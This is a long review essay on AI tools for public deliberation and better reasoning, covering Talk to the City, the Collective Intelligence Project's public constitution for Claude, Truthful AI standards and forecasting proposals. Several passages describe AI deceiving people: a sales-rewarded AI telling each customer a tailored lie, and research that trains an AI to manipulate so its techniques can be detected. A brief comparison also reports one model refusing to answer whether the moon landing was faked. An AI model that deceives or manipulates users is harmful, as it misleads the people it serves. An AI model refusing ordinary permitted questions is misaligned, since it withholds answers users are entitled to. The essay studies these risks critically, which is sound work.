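| Comment | Claim extracted | Subtopic |
|---|---|---|
| "I finish work at six and it's already shut." | The library should open in the evening. | Opening hours |
| "Nobody with a job can get there before five." | The library should open in the evening. | Opening hours |
| "Open later, but not if we lose the children's librarian." | The library should open in the evening. | Opening hours |
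| "Teenagers make it unbearable after school." | Teenagers rely on the library after school. | Young people |
| "It's the only warm place my son can go after school." | Teenagers rely on the library after school. | Young people |
| "I can't get my wheelchair over the front step." | The entrance needs a ramp. | Building |

After merging, the report leads with evening opening, supported by three quotations. One of the three residents attached a condition, which the claim omits. The town could dismiss the children's librarian to pay for the longer hours and still count that resident as a supporter. The two comments about teenagers conflict, but the model has summarized both in one bland sentence. The wheelchair user's comment comes last because the report orders topics by number of claims, not by importance. With thousands of comments, a general claim about maintenance might replace the one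 about the ramp.

A careful reader could catch the first two mistakes by opening the linked quotations. A comment that the model left out has no link, so the reader could find it only by going back to the raw comments, which is the work the software is supposed to save.

The organiser also has a lot of influence. According to the AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024), organisers can edit the instructions to the model, including the number of groups, the suggested themes and how readily it merges claims. They could make a dispute look large or small without altering any quotations. Turan and McKenzie argue that a language model makes a relatively impartial analyst because it has no stake in the outcome, but that doesn't protect against an organiser who has one. They also warn that training a model to avoid offensive language may lead it to misreport offensive opinions.

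In 2024, a report on about 100 paragraph-long answers usually cost less than $10. Each report describes opinion at one moment. Colleen McKenzie, one of the tool's developers, said in a recorded discussion that it was already in use for analysing what people had said, but that the institute had not yet built a way for them to respond to the summary and develop the conversation further.

### Accuracy in Michigan and Taiwan

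The institute's most careful check of the reports involved only 12 people, ten of whom had been in prison. In the summer of 2023, it worked with Silent Cry, a nonprofit that serves formerly incarcerated people and their families, on about eight hours of video interviews in Michigan. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, extracted 529 claims, and each participant reviewed the claims attributed to them.

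Participants flagged 26 of the 529 claims, or 4.9%, and six of the 12 participants flagged none. Of the flagged claims, seven were inaccurate, four were under the wrong topic, and 15 were duplicates or claims that participants wanted removed for other reasons. So 11 claims, about 2% of the total, were clearly the model's errors of meaning or placement. The institute found no invented claims. Asking the speakers themselves was a good test of whether the claims matched what they meant.

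The test could not measure omissions, because participants reviewed only the claims that the model had produced. Turan and McKenzie report a serious omission. One woman left prison, could not find housing despite doing everything right, and moved into an abandoned house because she felt safest there. She repaired it over the years, and the owner eventually signed it over to her. No version of the report included her story among the quotations supporting better access to housing. The model identified general points well but was poor at selecting the story most likely to move a legislator.

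Turan and McKenzie later cite the 5% figure as evidence that language models can summarise large discussions with reasonable accuracy, but 12 interviews are weak support for such a broad claim. The institute's process card gives a less favourable range, with up to 10% of extracted opinions redundant or misfiled in the reports so far. Both figures come from the tool's developers. In May 2024 they were also comparing its output with that of older text-analysis programs. This comparison could show whether language models are an improvement, but not whether a report is faithful to the comments. To test that, independent analysts would need to read a sample of the raw comments without seeing the report, list the views they found, and count how many the software had missed.

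A larger trial took place in Taiwan, where the government had experimented for years with Polis, a survey tool in which people vote on each other's statements. The AI Objectives Institute's *Talk to the City* page lists a report on a 2023 public consultation about generative AI that Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, ran with the Collective Intelligence Project. Later that year, the Taiwan AI Academy held five workshops on subjects such as medical data and education, where more than 400 people expressed over 2,000 opinions. The organisers worked with the digital ministry to process the transcripts using Talk to the City.

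The software found themes that cut across the workshops, such as AI's effects on society and culture, which an analyst reading one workshop at a time might have missed. It also made mistakes like the one in the library example. One participant asked whether smart wheelchairs would reduce patients' trips to hospital, and another asked whether technology would mean fewer people accompanying patients there. The model combined these questions into a claim that caregivers might visit the hospital less often. Asking for fewer topics made such mistakes more likely, so the organisers accepted a long report that was hard to skim.

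Several experienced users of online deliberation tools told the institute and the ministry that the report conveyed context better than earlier tools had. This is encouraging, but the interviewers had a stake in the answer. Turan and McKenzie don't identify any policy that changed because of the report.

A trial at the Mina Foundation, which oversees a blockchain, went less well because people gave the model little text to analyze. Fewer than half of the members responded, and many voted on proposals without giving reasons. The institute concluded that a chatbot might get fuller answers by asking follow-up questions.

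### Broad listening in Japan

Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer and science-fiction writer, ran for governor of Tokyo in July 2024, and the campaign used Talk to the City to map what people were saying online. Anno calls this broad listening, the reverse of broadcasting, because one candidate listens to many people. The campaign also posted its manifesto on GitHub, a site where programmers propose changes to shared files, and accepted edits from the public during the race. Anno came fifth, with about 154,000 votes.

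Talk to the City's influence is hard to measure because a map of opinions may change what a candidate pays attention to without leaving a record. By contrast, anyone can use GitHub's history of every edit to trace a change in the manifesto to the suggestion behind it.

Broad listening remained in use after the campaign. Tokyo's metropolitan government used it to analyse public comments on its long-term strategy for 2050. In 2025 Digital Democracy 2030, a project that Anno helped start, released Kouchou AI, an open-source Japanese tool adapted from Talk to the City. Anno founded a political party, Team Mirai, that May and won a seat in the upper house of parliament in July. For its manifesto the party relied heavily on another program, Idobata, in which a chatbot discusses a visitor's idea and turns it into a proposed edit. This approach is close to the remedy that the institute had suggested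 after the Mina trial. Because the party relied so heavily on Idobata, its electoral success is weak evidence about Talk to the City.

Kouchou AI is clear evidence that the institute's software influenced other builders, but much weaker evidence that the white paper did, since developers can reuse the code without having a view on the paper's comparison between markets and AI systems.

### The other projects and the institute in 2026

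The institute's most ambitious engineering proposal was a prototype of the Open Agency Architecture, a design by the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad. Under this design, an institution would divide a problem among limited, verified components, some of them human, instead of giving it all to one powerful AI. People would oversee the points where the components connect. In its *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency*, the institute planned to begin with small decision-making tools for particular fields. It hoped to show that the modular design could at least match a single large model on restricted tasks. Dalrymple went on to direct Safeguarded AI, a British government research programme with related aims.

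Moral Mirror, a journaling aid for helping people understand their own values, reached the proof-of-concept stage. Lucid Lens would have shown readers the source and intent behind a text, much like the browser layer that Forethought sketched in 2025. The institute also proposed an observatory to give early warning of supply-chain disruptions, wargames about transformative AI, and a comparative study of markets and machine learning. It is hard to find public evidence that people outside the institute regularly use any of these. Some may have lapsed, since small nonprofits often drop projects or hand them to others without announcing it.

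*Talk to the City* was still available in September 2025, when its code documentation linked to a live version. By March 2026 the AI Objectives Institute described itself as a lab "decoding and realigning the incentives that determine AI futures," and was hiring economists, engineers and writers. That emphasis on incentives is closer to Eckersley's original interest in markets than to summarising public comments.

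## The Collective Intelligence Project's plan for public input into AI

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) published its white paper in February 2023, the same month the AI Objectives Institute published its own. CIP shared the institute's worry that markets pursue too narrow a goal, but put more weight on who gets to decide what a powerful technology is for. Siddarth, Huang and Jasmine Wang, who launched the project, described it as an incubator for new ways of governing such technology.

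The paper's central idea is the "transformative technology trilemma." CIP thinks people usually assume that society must give up one of three things: progress, safety or participation, meaning the public's say in what happens. This produces three camps:

- Capitalist acceleration gives up safety. Companies race for profit, and the public takes part only by buying and investing. A startup might use gene editing to alter a pathogen with hardly anyone checking.
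- Authoritarian technocracy gives up participation. A few trusted bodies control dangerous technology, perhaps through mass surveillance. CIP's example is China's zero-Covid policy, which the government dropped abruptly after protests.
- Shared stagnation gives up progress. Communities keep control by restricting new technology, and may go without nuclear power or new medicines as a result.

CIP believes that better institutions could provide all three things, although a trilemma normally means that nobody can have them all. It thinks people should settle any real trade-offs using evidence and public input. The paper supports this with examples but doesn't test it. Its third camp is also a bit of a caricature, since it groups EU regulation and antitrust policy with calls to end economic growth.

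CIP proposed two lines of research. The first was value elicitation, which means finding out what people want and combining their answers. Possible methods included assemblies of citizens chosen by lot and liquid democracy, in which voters can lend their vote to someone they trust. The second was redesigning the institutions that build technology, starting with a "CI corporation" that would cap investors' returns. CIP thought it needed both because learning what the public values is of little use if no institution acts on it.

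The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) made faster progress on the first line of work. During 2023 it held "alignment assemblies," public consultations on AI run with organisations that could use the results, including Taiwan's digital ministry, OpenAI and the copyright-licensing nonprofit Creative Commons. In the OpenAI assembly, members of the American public ranked the risks of language models. CIP's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* includes a response from OpenAI and calls the company a "committed audience," which implies that it agreed to listen but not to take any particular action.

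### How Polis finds agreement

The best-documented assembly used the survey tool Polis. Participants vote "agree," "disagree" or "pass" on each other's short statements. They can add their own statements but can't reply to anyone else's, so they can't argue back and forth.

Polis puts the votes in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then uses principal components analysis to turn the table into a two-dimensional map, on which people who voted alike appear close together, and *k*-means clustering to divide the map into opinion groups. The groups come entirely from the votes, so nobody has to say which party they support.

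Polis then gives each statement a score for "group-aware consensus." It estimates the probability that a random member of each group would agree, and multiplies these probabilities together. Suppose 1,000 people vote on rules for ride-hailing apps, with 700 in group A and 300 in group B:

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers should need a taxi licence. | 95% | 30% | 75.5% | 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 |
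| Every trip should carry insurance. | 72% | 74% | 72.6% | 0.72 × 0.74 = 0.533 |

The licence would come first in a simple vote, but insurance has a much higher consensus score because most of group B rejects the licence and the score gives each group equal weight, whatever its size.

This partly answers a worry in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which describes the use of Polis with Anthropic as a kind of majority rule. But the score protects only minorities that appear as a group on the map. If wheelchair users are 5% of each of two groups and all reject a statement that everyone else accepts, the statement still scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

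### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly through Constitutional AI. A model produces two answers to a prompt, another model judges which fits a written principle better, and training pushes the first model toward the preferred kind of answer. The list of principles is the constitution. Anthropic's staff had chosen the principles themselves, and in 2023 the company and CIP tried getting them from the public instead. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe what they did:

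1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region, though not by race. Two screening questions removed anyone who hadn't recently read about and discussed generative AI, because people in the pilots had been confused.
2. The team started the discussion with 21 example statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Participants had to cast 30 votes, or vote on everything available, before adding anything.
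3. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. (Huang and colleagues give 34, which is actually the number of votes per submitted statement.)
4. CIP's moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they thought training couldn't achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity." That left 275 statements.
5. Researchers ranked these by consensus score. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took statements from the top until they had 95 too.
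6. They merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The finished constitution had 75 principles, according to Anthropic (2023).

The cut-off was a consensus score of 0.723. Polis had found two opinion groups, so a statement needed roughly 85% support in both. This high threshold excluded the most political questions. One group wanted the AI to put the common good ahead of individual rights and the other wanted the reverse, so neither statement was included. The statement "AI should be an ordained minister" was also left out because very few people supported it.

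Huang and colleagues take the broad agreement as a sign that public input could cross partisan lines. This is encouraging, but agreeing that an AI should be respectful is much easier than agreeing on what it should say about abortion. The researchers acknowledge that people may share a principle but disagree on how to apply it, and that they left the model to settle conflicts between principles.

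About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

### What changed in the model

The team trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. Human raters also compared both with Claude Instant 1.2, an existing Anthropic model, which sets the zero point for the last two rows:

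| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as an Elo rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as an Elo rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

In Elo, the rating system used in chess, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call that gap only just statistically significant. They also label the score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it's unclear which model did better.

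The clearest difference was in social bias. The test, called BBQ, asks questions that the given facts can't answer and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype. The public's model had lower bias scores in all nine categories, with an especially large drop for disability, which fits the extra principle on accessibility. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account from October 2023, calls this a "clear but small difference." The team trained only one model on each constitution, so it's also hard to know how much the scores would have changed if it had repeated the same training.

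The models also differed in how they answered. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real and the other refused to answer. On opinion polls, the public's model declined more often, which made its answers 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group. The researchers picked prompts they expected the models to answer differently, so the individual examples don't show how often ordinary users would notice a difference.

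None of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution, and in February 2025 *C3AI* (2025) still described adherence to specific principles as uninvestigated. Anthropic also thinks it probably made a mistake by training both models on the same set of prompts, because some of the public's principles were irrelevant to those prompts. If no prompt involves disability, for example, a principle about disability has little effect on training. The company doubted that the team could have done the training without help from the people who invented the method.

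### What followed, and the 2024 roadmap

*A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024), by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), states that the version of Claude released that March was "based on the constitution we created." Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3 describes a much smaller change, mentioning one principle added from the experiment, on respect for disability rights. This is still the best public evidence that any of CIP's consultations changed a commercial model. Anthropic kept control of the rest of the constitution, and in January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a long document written mainly by its own staff.

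The roadmap turned the white paper's broad programme into six priorities for 2024. CIP wanted more training on public preferences, and a role for the public at other stages of an AI system's life. Citizens might set "red lines" that would stop a company releasing a model, or sit on juries that decide what to do after a serious incident. The other priorities were to link open-source programmers with people who run public consultations, hold assemblies in five more regions, build AI tools for deliberation, and test new kinds of institution.

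CIP had learned by then that "there is more to democracy than public input." The roadmap gives more space to data, computing power and the people who label training data, none of which a chatbot's constitution addresses. The results reported for the previous year do not include the CI corporation, which the white paper had called its first pilot.

### Global Dialogues and Weval

CIP's next projects did not require access to a company's training process. One of them, Global Dialogues, is a repeated international consultation that moved beyond its pilot stage in February 2025. CIP finds participants through Prolific, an online marketplace for research volunteers. They spend 15 minutes to an hour answering questions and voting on each other's answers.

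The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. The organization's *Democracy and AI* (2025), a review of the same year, reports six rounds and over 10,000 people. The lower participant total fits better with recent rounds, which have had a little over 1,000 people each.

Round 9, in August 2026, had 1,103 participants in 69 countries. When asked how they would like their community to make decisions, 49.7% chose to decide for themselves with an AI explaining the issues, and 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them. While 38% wanted AI to look for common ground whenever it might be useful, only 13.5% would base new policies or rules on what it found.

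CIP says the survey isn't a nationally representative poll. Two-thirds of the participants were under 35, and all of them needed reliable internet access. In the 2025 review, 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local representatives. In August 2026, 36.6% agreed with a similar statement about elected representatives. Opinion may have shifted, but differences in the wording or the sample could also explain the gap.

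Weval is meant to give such findings some influence over AI developers. People who know a subject write test questions and criteria for a good answer, and Weval uses them to compare AI models. For a test of political bias, about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria. Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, CIP and civil society groups asked chatbots practical questions about voting, and most models gave generic, irrelevant replies. CIP's latest evaluation, reported in October 2026, was about free expression and drew on 2,200 people in the United States, Britain and India.

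The largest related effort is Samiksha, which CIP launched in India with Microsoft Research and Karya, an organisation that pays people across the country for small data tasks. It has gathered more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and over 100,000 human judgements of the answers. These tests can reveal faults that an English-language test would miss, even if no developer consults the public about its values.

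It is harder to show that Weval's evaluations or the Dialogues changed anyone's decisions. CIP says in its review that Weval's evaluations influenced "model tuning, safety decisions, and release planning" in 2025, and that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used findings from the Dialogues. The review doesn't name a model that a company altered or delayed, or a contract that a government refused. Companies sometimes keep such decisions private, so there may be cases that outsiders don't know about. OpenAI has hosted an event for a CIP competition and supplied one of the judges, which shows interest in the work but doesn't show that OpenAI changed its products.

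### Consultation without power

The main objection to seeking public input is that a company can ask people what they want and then do as it likes. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* surveys the field, singles out CIP and an OpenAI grant programme as the most ambitious efforts, and finds that very little has come of the many calls for public input. Consultation may do harm if it makes a company look accountable while its executives still make every important decision. *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024) calls the Anthropic experiment promising but notes that no standard existed for judging how democratic such a process was.

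CIP accepts much of this. Its roadmap calls public input "necessary but not sufficient" and envisions institutions that can "compel action" by 2030. It suggests that AI companies create permanent councils to represent the public, building on Meta's Oversight Board and a standing citizens' council in Belgium. In *Democratizing AI*, Schneider describes joining CIP to work on bringing democracy into the companies themselves. In the August 2026 survey, 48.7% of participants said a main obstacle to having a say in their community was that their view wouldn't change anything. CIP conceded that no amount of technology would fix the underlying imbalance of power.

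CIP's more immediate way of bringing public input into AI is evaluation. Dai (2026) argues in *Who is the public?* that decision-makers rarely listen to people's experiences of AI but sometimes respond to test results. CIP hopes that by 2027 several governments and companies will use its evaluations when they release, buy or oversee AI models. Government purchasing seems the most promising of these uses, because a health ministry that refuses to buy a model that fails in Hindi gives the developer a reason to fix it. But the ministry would hold that power, and CIP would have to persuade it to use the test.

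Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to help set the pace of AI development. Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, is a senior research fellow at CIP. Landemore and Tang think the companies and governments racing to build AI would mostly prefer to slow down together, but each fears that the others will keep going. Outside inspectors could check who was keeping to the agreed pace, and an assembly that all sides trusted could vouch for the arrangement. On this view, the assembly could help without enforcement power by making each side more confident in the others. But reassurance won't be enough if the US or Chinese government would rather win the race than slow down together.

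## The 2024 lists of AI-for-epistemics projects

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), published a year before ChatGPT came out, addressed how users can know whether to believe an AI model's answers. It proposed standards of truthfulness for AI systems and institutions to enforce them. Finnveden, a co-author, returned to the idea in the first of his 2024 lists.

Their main worry was an AI whose makers reward it for results such as sales. It would learn to say whatever brings in sales, true or not, and could tell each of a million customers the lie most likely to work on that person. It could also tell experts the truth and lie only to people who wouldn't notice. Many laws against falsehood require an intention to deceive, and it is unclear whether an AI has intentions.

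Evans and colleagues distinguish an honest AI, which asserts only what it believes, from a truthful one, which asserts almost nothing false. They would enforce truthfulness, since outsiders can check a statement against the facts without working out what the model believes. Requiring only honesty would also leave a loophole, because an AI rewarded both for honesty and for making a profitable false claim may come to believe the claim.

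No system can avoid every error, so they propose a ban on "negligent falsehoods," statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI of the time could feasibly have recognised this. Suppose an AI travel agent tells a customer that a hotel is five minutes from the beach when it is forty. The statement is negligent if the agent had a map, but not if the hotel supplied a false address and nothing contradicted it. The standard would get stricter as AI improved.

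Certifiers would examine a system before release, and adjudicators would rule on disputed statements afterwards. Certifiers would need full access to the system and a way to confirm that the released version is the one they examined. Adjudicators would need records of what the AI said, and the power to punish. A certifier might block a new design that it doesn't know how to evaluate, and politicians who controlled the adjudicators could use them to censor. Evans and colleagues take this danger seriously, so they want AI systems to stay free to propose unorthodox theories and don't want adjudicators to rely heavily on precedent. That would help fair-minded adjudicators stay open to new ideas, but it would do little to restrain a government that appoints its own supporters.

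The standard also permits true statements that mislead. A suspicious user could ask the AI whether a trusted third party would call its last answer misleading. If so, an AI that never states falsehoods would have to say yes or decline to answer, and a refusal would warn the user.

### Finnveden's first list

Forethought's *Project ideas* covers much more than truthful chatbots. Finnveden begins with why AI might improve people's beliefs. People could have better grounds for trusting an AI's motives than a human expert's, though this may depend on progress in alignment. AI would also make research cheap enough to settle questions that are now too expensive to investigate thoroughly. And because researchers can control what an AI has read, they can repeatedly test a way of reasoning on questions whose answers the AI has never seen. This is much harder with people, who already know how recent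 events turned out.

AI could also make beliefs worse. It might become far more persuasive than any human, since it can practise in conversations with people all over the world. People might have their AI assistants screen out opinions they find repellent, and so never learn that some of those opinions were right. People have so far needed fairly accurate beliefs to gain and keep influence. Finnveden also worries that if AI made all their decisions, they could believe almost anything without losing influence.

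Finnveden argues against leaving this work until better AI can do it more easily, because AI may create new dangers before it can give good advice about them, and some opportunities will expire. A reputation for reliability takes years to earn, so work on building a trusted institution has to start early. He also describes a veil of ignorance. Nobody yet knows what a very capable AI analyst would conclude about rent control, for example, so supporters and opponents could both agree to give its findings some weight. Once they know its conclusion, the losing side has a reason to call the method unreliable, and might do so even after agreeing to trust it, because such a promise is easy to break.

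The list includes technical work, efforts to get reliable AI used and trusted, and measures against AI persuasion. Finnveden would like an AI that can argue for any ideology well enough to pass for a believer, and another that searches a user's opinions for contradictions. He also suggests asking officials, AI researchers and ordinary voters what evidence would convince them that an AI was reliable.

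One of his two favourite projects is an organisation that would use the best available AI to investigate important questions. His model is GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates charities and publishes its reasoning in enough detail for readers to check. With AI doing much of the research, a similar group could cover many more subjects. A government version, which might resemble the Congressional Budget Office, the nonpartisan US agency that estimates what bills would cost, would make officials less dependent on AI companies for advice.

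Finnveden's other favourite is legislation against bad persuasion, though he isn't sure what it should look like. If a political campaign pays for an AI that talks to voters, the law might require the AI to cite a source for every claim, or to take the same position with everyone. Another law might ban companies from paying to change what another company's chatbot says, so that an airline couldn't buy more favourable answers about its safety record. These rules would stop a campaign from promising opposite things to different voters, but not from telling everybody the same falsehood and citing a bad source for it. Finnveden suggests running experiments to measure how much harder such rules make it for an AI to instil false beliefs, and how much less useful they make it.

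### Choosing projects that last

In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (August 2024), Finnveden had become more concerned about wasted effort. He expected that a lot of work that improved AI's reasoning in the short run would stop mattering after a couple of years.

One cause is a pattern in AI research that the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the "bitter lesson," in which methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human expertise. Finnveden therefore favours projects that become more useful as computing power grows. The other cause is commercial. For example, companies already have huge incentives to make AI agents that work for longer without help, so a small nonprofit would add little.

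Software that writes and settles forecasting questions passes both tests. One AI reads the news and writes a question, such as whether a strike will end by Friday. Another estimates the probability, and a third checks Friday's reports and records the answer. A thousand questions a day would produce 365,000 scored forecasts a year, and more computing power would produce more. Finnveden did not think industry was already putting huge efforts into this. His main concern was that the models of 2024 might not be quite good enough to make it easy.

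Finnveden rejects forecasting assistants that follow a fixed recipe, such as looking up how often similar events have happened, listing arguments on each side, and then adjusting the estimate. This might help a weak model, but a stronger one can decide for itself when each step is useful. He expects future forecasters to work without hard-coded steps, so the recipe would add little. He also rejects some tools as too narrow, such as software that finds and combines randomised medical trials, which is close to what Elicit sells for systematic reviews.

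He also asks which AI abilities are worth advancing. One of his measures, asymmetric persuasion, compares an AI's ability to persuade people of true things with its ability to persuade them of anything. In an invented example, assistant A persuades 60% of undecided users when its claim is true and 50% when it is false, while assistant B persuades 45% and 10%. A is more persuasive, but if true and false claims are equally common, only 55% of the people it persuades end up with a true belief, compared with 82% for B.

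Finnveden cites a "web of lies" test in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, where the models of the time seemed significantly better at persuading people of truths than of falsehoods. To widen that gap, developers need to know which arguments work equally well for true and false conclusions. The researcher Tom Davidson proposed training an AI to manipulate people, studying its techniques and learning to detect them. This research is dual use, since it begins by building an AI that is good at manipulation. Finnveden considers experiments on people more time-sensitive than experiments on AI forecasters, because researchers can later train an AI that knows nothing of recent events but can't find people who know nothing of them.

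Finnveden also separates direct projects, which improve tools or norms themselves, from indirect ones, which use benchmarks and demonstrations to show people what AI will soon be able to do. He thinks indirect work is much easier. A demonstration can persuade people to invest and prepare even if its methods are soon outdated or a large company overtakes the group that made it. A good benchmark can also keep researchers trying to beat it for years.

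He most wants to impress people at AI companies and in governments. They will probably have privileged access to the best models when transformative AI arrives, and their decisions will matter most. He would like the companies to have their own forecasting teams. He guesses, without much confidence, that developers should improve their tools elsewhere before offering them to governments.

Finnveden is only "somewhat" convinced by the indirect approach. People may judge AI by a general impression of how smart it is, regardless of how it scores on a forecasting benchmark, and the rapid general progress since 2024 strengthens this worry. Human professionals also haven't widely adopted forecasting. Finnveden expects AI forecasting to spread more easily, because AI developers already measure performance numerically and don't have to change a profession's habits.

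### A call for founders and a prize for essays

In *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently*, published between the two lists, Benjamin Todd (2024) urged entrepreneurs to found organisations that use AI to improve forecasting and decisions. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He credits Shulman with first suggesting the idea, and Finnveden thanks Shulman for many of the ideas on his own list, so the two documents are not independent evidence that the idea is good.

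In Todd's plan, a company could begin with conventional work, perhaps inside a hedge fund or as a cheap rival to the big consultancies, to earn money and build credibility. It could also give political leaders a free version, so that they would already be using it when an urgent decision about AI came up. Todd warned founders, much as Finnveden did three months later, against building something that the next generation of models would make obsolete. Todd also saw a conflict between staying independent and getting money or access to the best models. A minister might reasonably hesitate to take free advice about an AI company from a firm that depends on that company.

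Cotton-Barratt's *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* offered $25,000 in prizes for ideas about automating kinds of thinking that are much harder to check than forecasts, which can be scored. He ran the contest in 2024 with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of AI. He used "wisdom" to mean roughly thinking that avoids large-scale errors, and "philosophy" to mean looking for answers by thinking when nobody can observe them. His example of cleverness without wisdom is a planner who makes each step follow well from the one before but forgets what the plan was for.

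The contest drew 90 entries, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. The judges, who included Stuhlmüller of Elicit, awarded ten runner-up prizes of $500 and four larger ones:

- Rudolf Laine won $7,000 for contrasting answers that people work out on the spot with lessons that experience has already turned into habits or culture. Laine thought much of wisdom was of the habitual kind.
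- Thane Ruthenis won $6,000 for defining philosophy as the search for new ways to divide the world into parts that people can study separately.
- Chris Leong won $4,000 for comparing four ways to train wise AI, including imitation of wise people, and for considering a "wisdom explosion" by analogy with an intelligence explosion.
- Gabriel Recchia won $3,000 for proposing datasets that teach or test skills such as spotting errors, splitting up tasks and noticing misleading statements.

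The judges published sharp criticisms as well as praise. David Manley, a philosopher, objected that a wise person follows inherited habits only sometimes and knows when to reject them. He advised Laine's readers to balance those essays with a runner-up by Oscar Delaney, who argued against making AI "wise" at all. If wisdom means intuitions that nobody can check, Delaney would rather have early advanced AI reason carefully and show its work. Ought had defended process supervision on similar grounds.

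Recchia's proposal is the easiest to act on because it needs neither a large budget nor access to unreleased models. However, Linh Chi Nguyen, another judge, thought it left too much open about what the datasets should contain. One runner-up, Maximilian Noichl, had already used AI tools to map some of the literature on the philosophy of AI.

### The tests and the open questions in 2026

Several of Finnveden's questions concern past-casting, or asking an AI that has seen nothing after some past date to predict what happened next. This would let researchers test a thirty-year forecast without waiting thirty years. He wanted to know how to date old text, whether training a model on text in date order would damage the model, and how to reuse the same data several times. A reader who searched the literature almost a year later found little on the topic.

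Since then, finance researchers have built some of the necessary models for their own work. A model trained on text about a past rise in share prices will appear to predict that rise well. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, avoid this problem with chat models trained only on text available before a fixed date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes small models trained from scratch, with a separate cutoff for each year from 2013 to 2024.

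*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) went much further back, with a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. Its term for such models, "vintage", comes from Evans, the first author of *Truthful AI*. Finnveden had expected gaps of a century or more to require mostly synthetic text. Descriptions of events after the cutoff were more surprising to the model, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, before the effect levelled off, according to an early result quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*. Surprise is a crude measure of foresight, because unfamiliar words can also make a description surprising.

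Zhao and Zhu (2026) come closest to Finnveden's questions about date order in *Specialists Learn Faster*. They generated biographies of at least 25,000 fictional people whose jobs and other details changed between 2000 and 2024, and trained small models on the records either in date order or shuffled. On each of five passes through the data, a date-ordered model learned what it had just read and forgot earlier years, while a shuffled model did well on all years. But the date-ordered models needed 27% to 58% fewer training steps to learn a new fact.

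Zhao and Zhu estimate the number of steps by dividing a model's initial distance from the new answer by the speed at which training closes it. In one comparison, the date-ordered model was worse on distance, starting about 27% further away, but better on its initial gradient, roughly the strength of the push toward the new answer, which was 2.8 times as large. So Finnveden was right to worry about reusing data. The experiments measured how models learn facts, so they don't show whether date-ordered training produces better forecasters.

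It may be possible to keep continually trained models from forgetting what they learned earlier. *TiC-LM* (2025) trained models on 114 successive web crawls, and they forgot much of the older material unless some of it was mixed back in. With that mixing, a continually trained model could match models retrained from scratch, though not on every test. The method suits past-casting because old text doesn't reveal later events.

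The text is still hard to date. According to *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), only about 30% to 40% of the web addresses in the crawls it used were new. The rest had been crawled before, and their pages might have changed since, so the first appearance of an address doesn't show when the current text was written.

As Finnveden expected, companies invested heavily in AI agents without encouragement from nonprofits. OpenAI's deep research, which the company trained end to end, also fits his prediction that flexible systems would replace fixed recipes. Daily Oracle, a benchmark that draws questions and answers from each day's news, is an early form of the question-writing project that passed his tests. The result of the commercial test is less clear for past-casting, because investors turned out to have their own reasons to want dated models.

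Faster progress makes his preference for lasting work harder to defend. If the order in which capabilities arrive matters as much as Forethought suggests, a tool that will be obsolete in a year can still be worth building, provided people use it for important decisions before then.

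## Forethought's argument for building useful AI tools early

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security*, by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, makes the fullest case for building useful AI tools early. They argue that some AI applications would lower the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse, and that people can speed up their arrival. When AI is improving quickly, a small change in timing can have a large effect. A single group can start this work without first getting everyone else to agree.

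### Tools that might lower the risk

Forethought sorts the promising applications by the job they would do:

- Epistemic applications would help people see problems coming and work out what to do about them. They include AI forecasters, fact-checkers and aids to moral and philosophical thinking.
- Coordination-enabling applications would help groups agree on a plan and keep to it. They include automated negotiation, treaty verification, and monitoring that could catch weapons-builders without exposing everyone else's private affairs.
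- Risk-targeted applications would deal with one danger directly, for example by automating AI safety research, tightening information security or detecting new pathogens.

In a podcast about the paper, Vaintrob half-jokingly called the risk-targeted group a "cop-out," because it can include almost any work on a serious risk. Fin Moorhouse, the host, doubted that cybersecurity needed outside help, because AI companies and governments would already pay billions for it. Vaintrob replied that governments clearly spend too little, and so do companies in fields such as biotechnology. Sceptics of automated safety research ask how it differs from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best.

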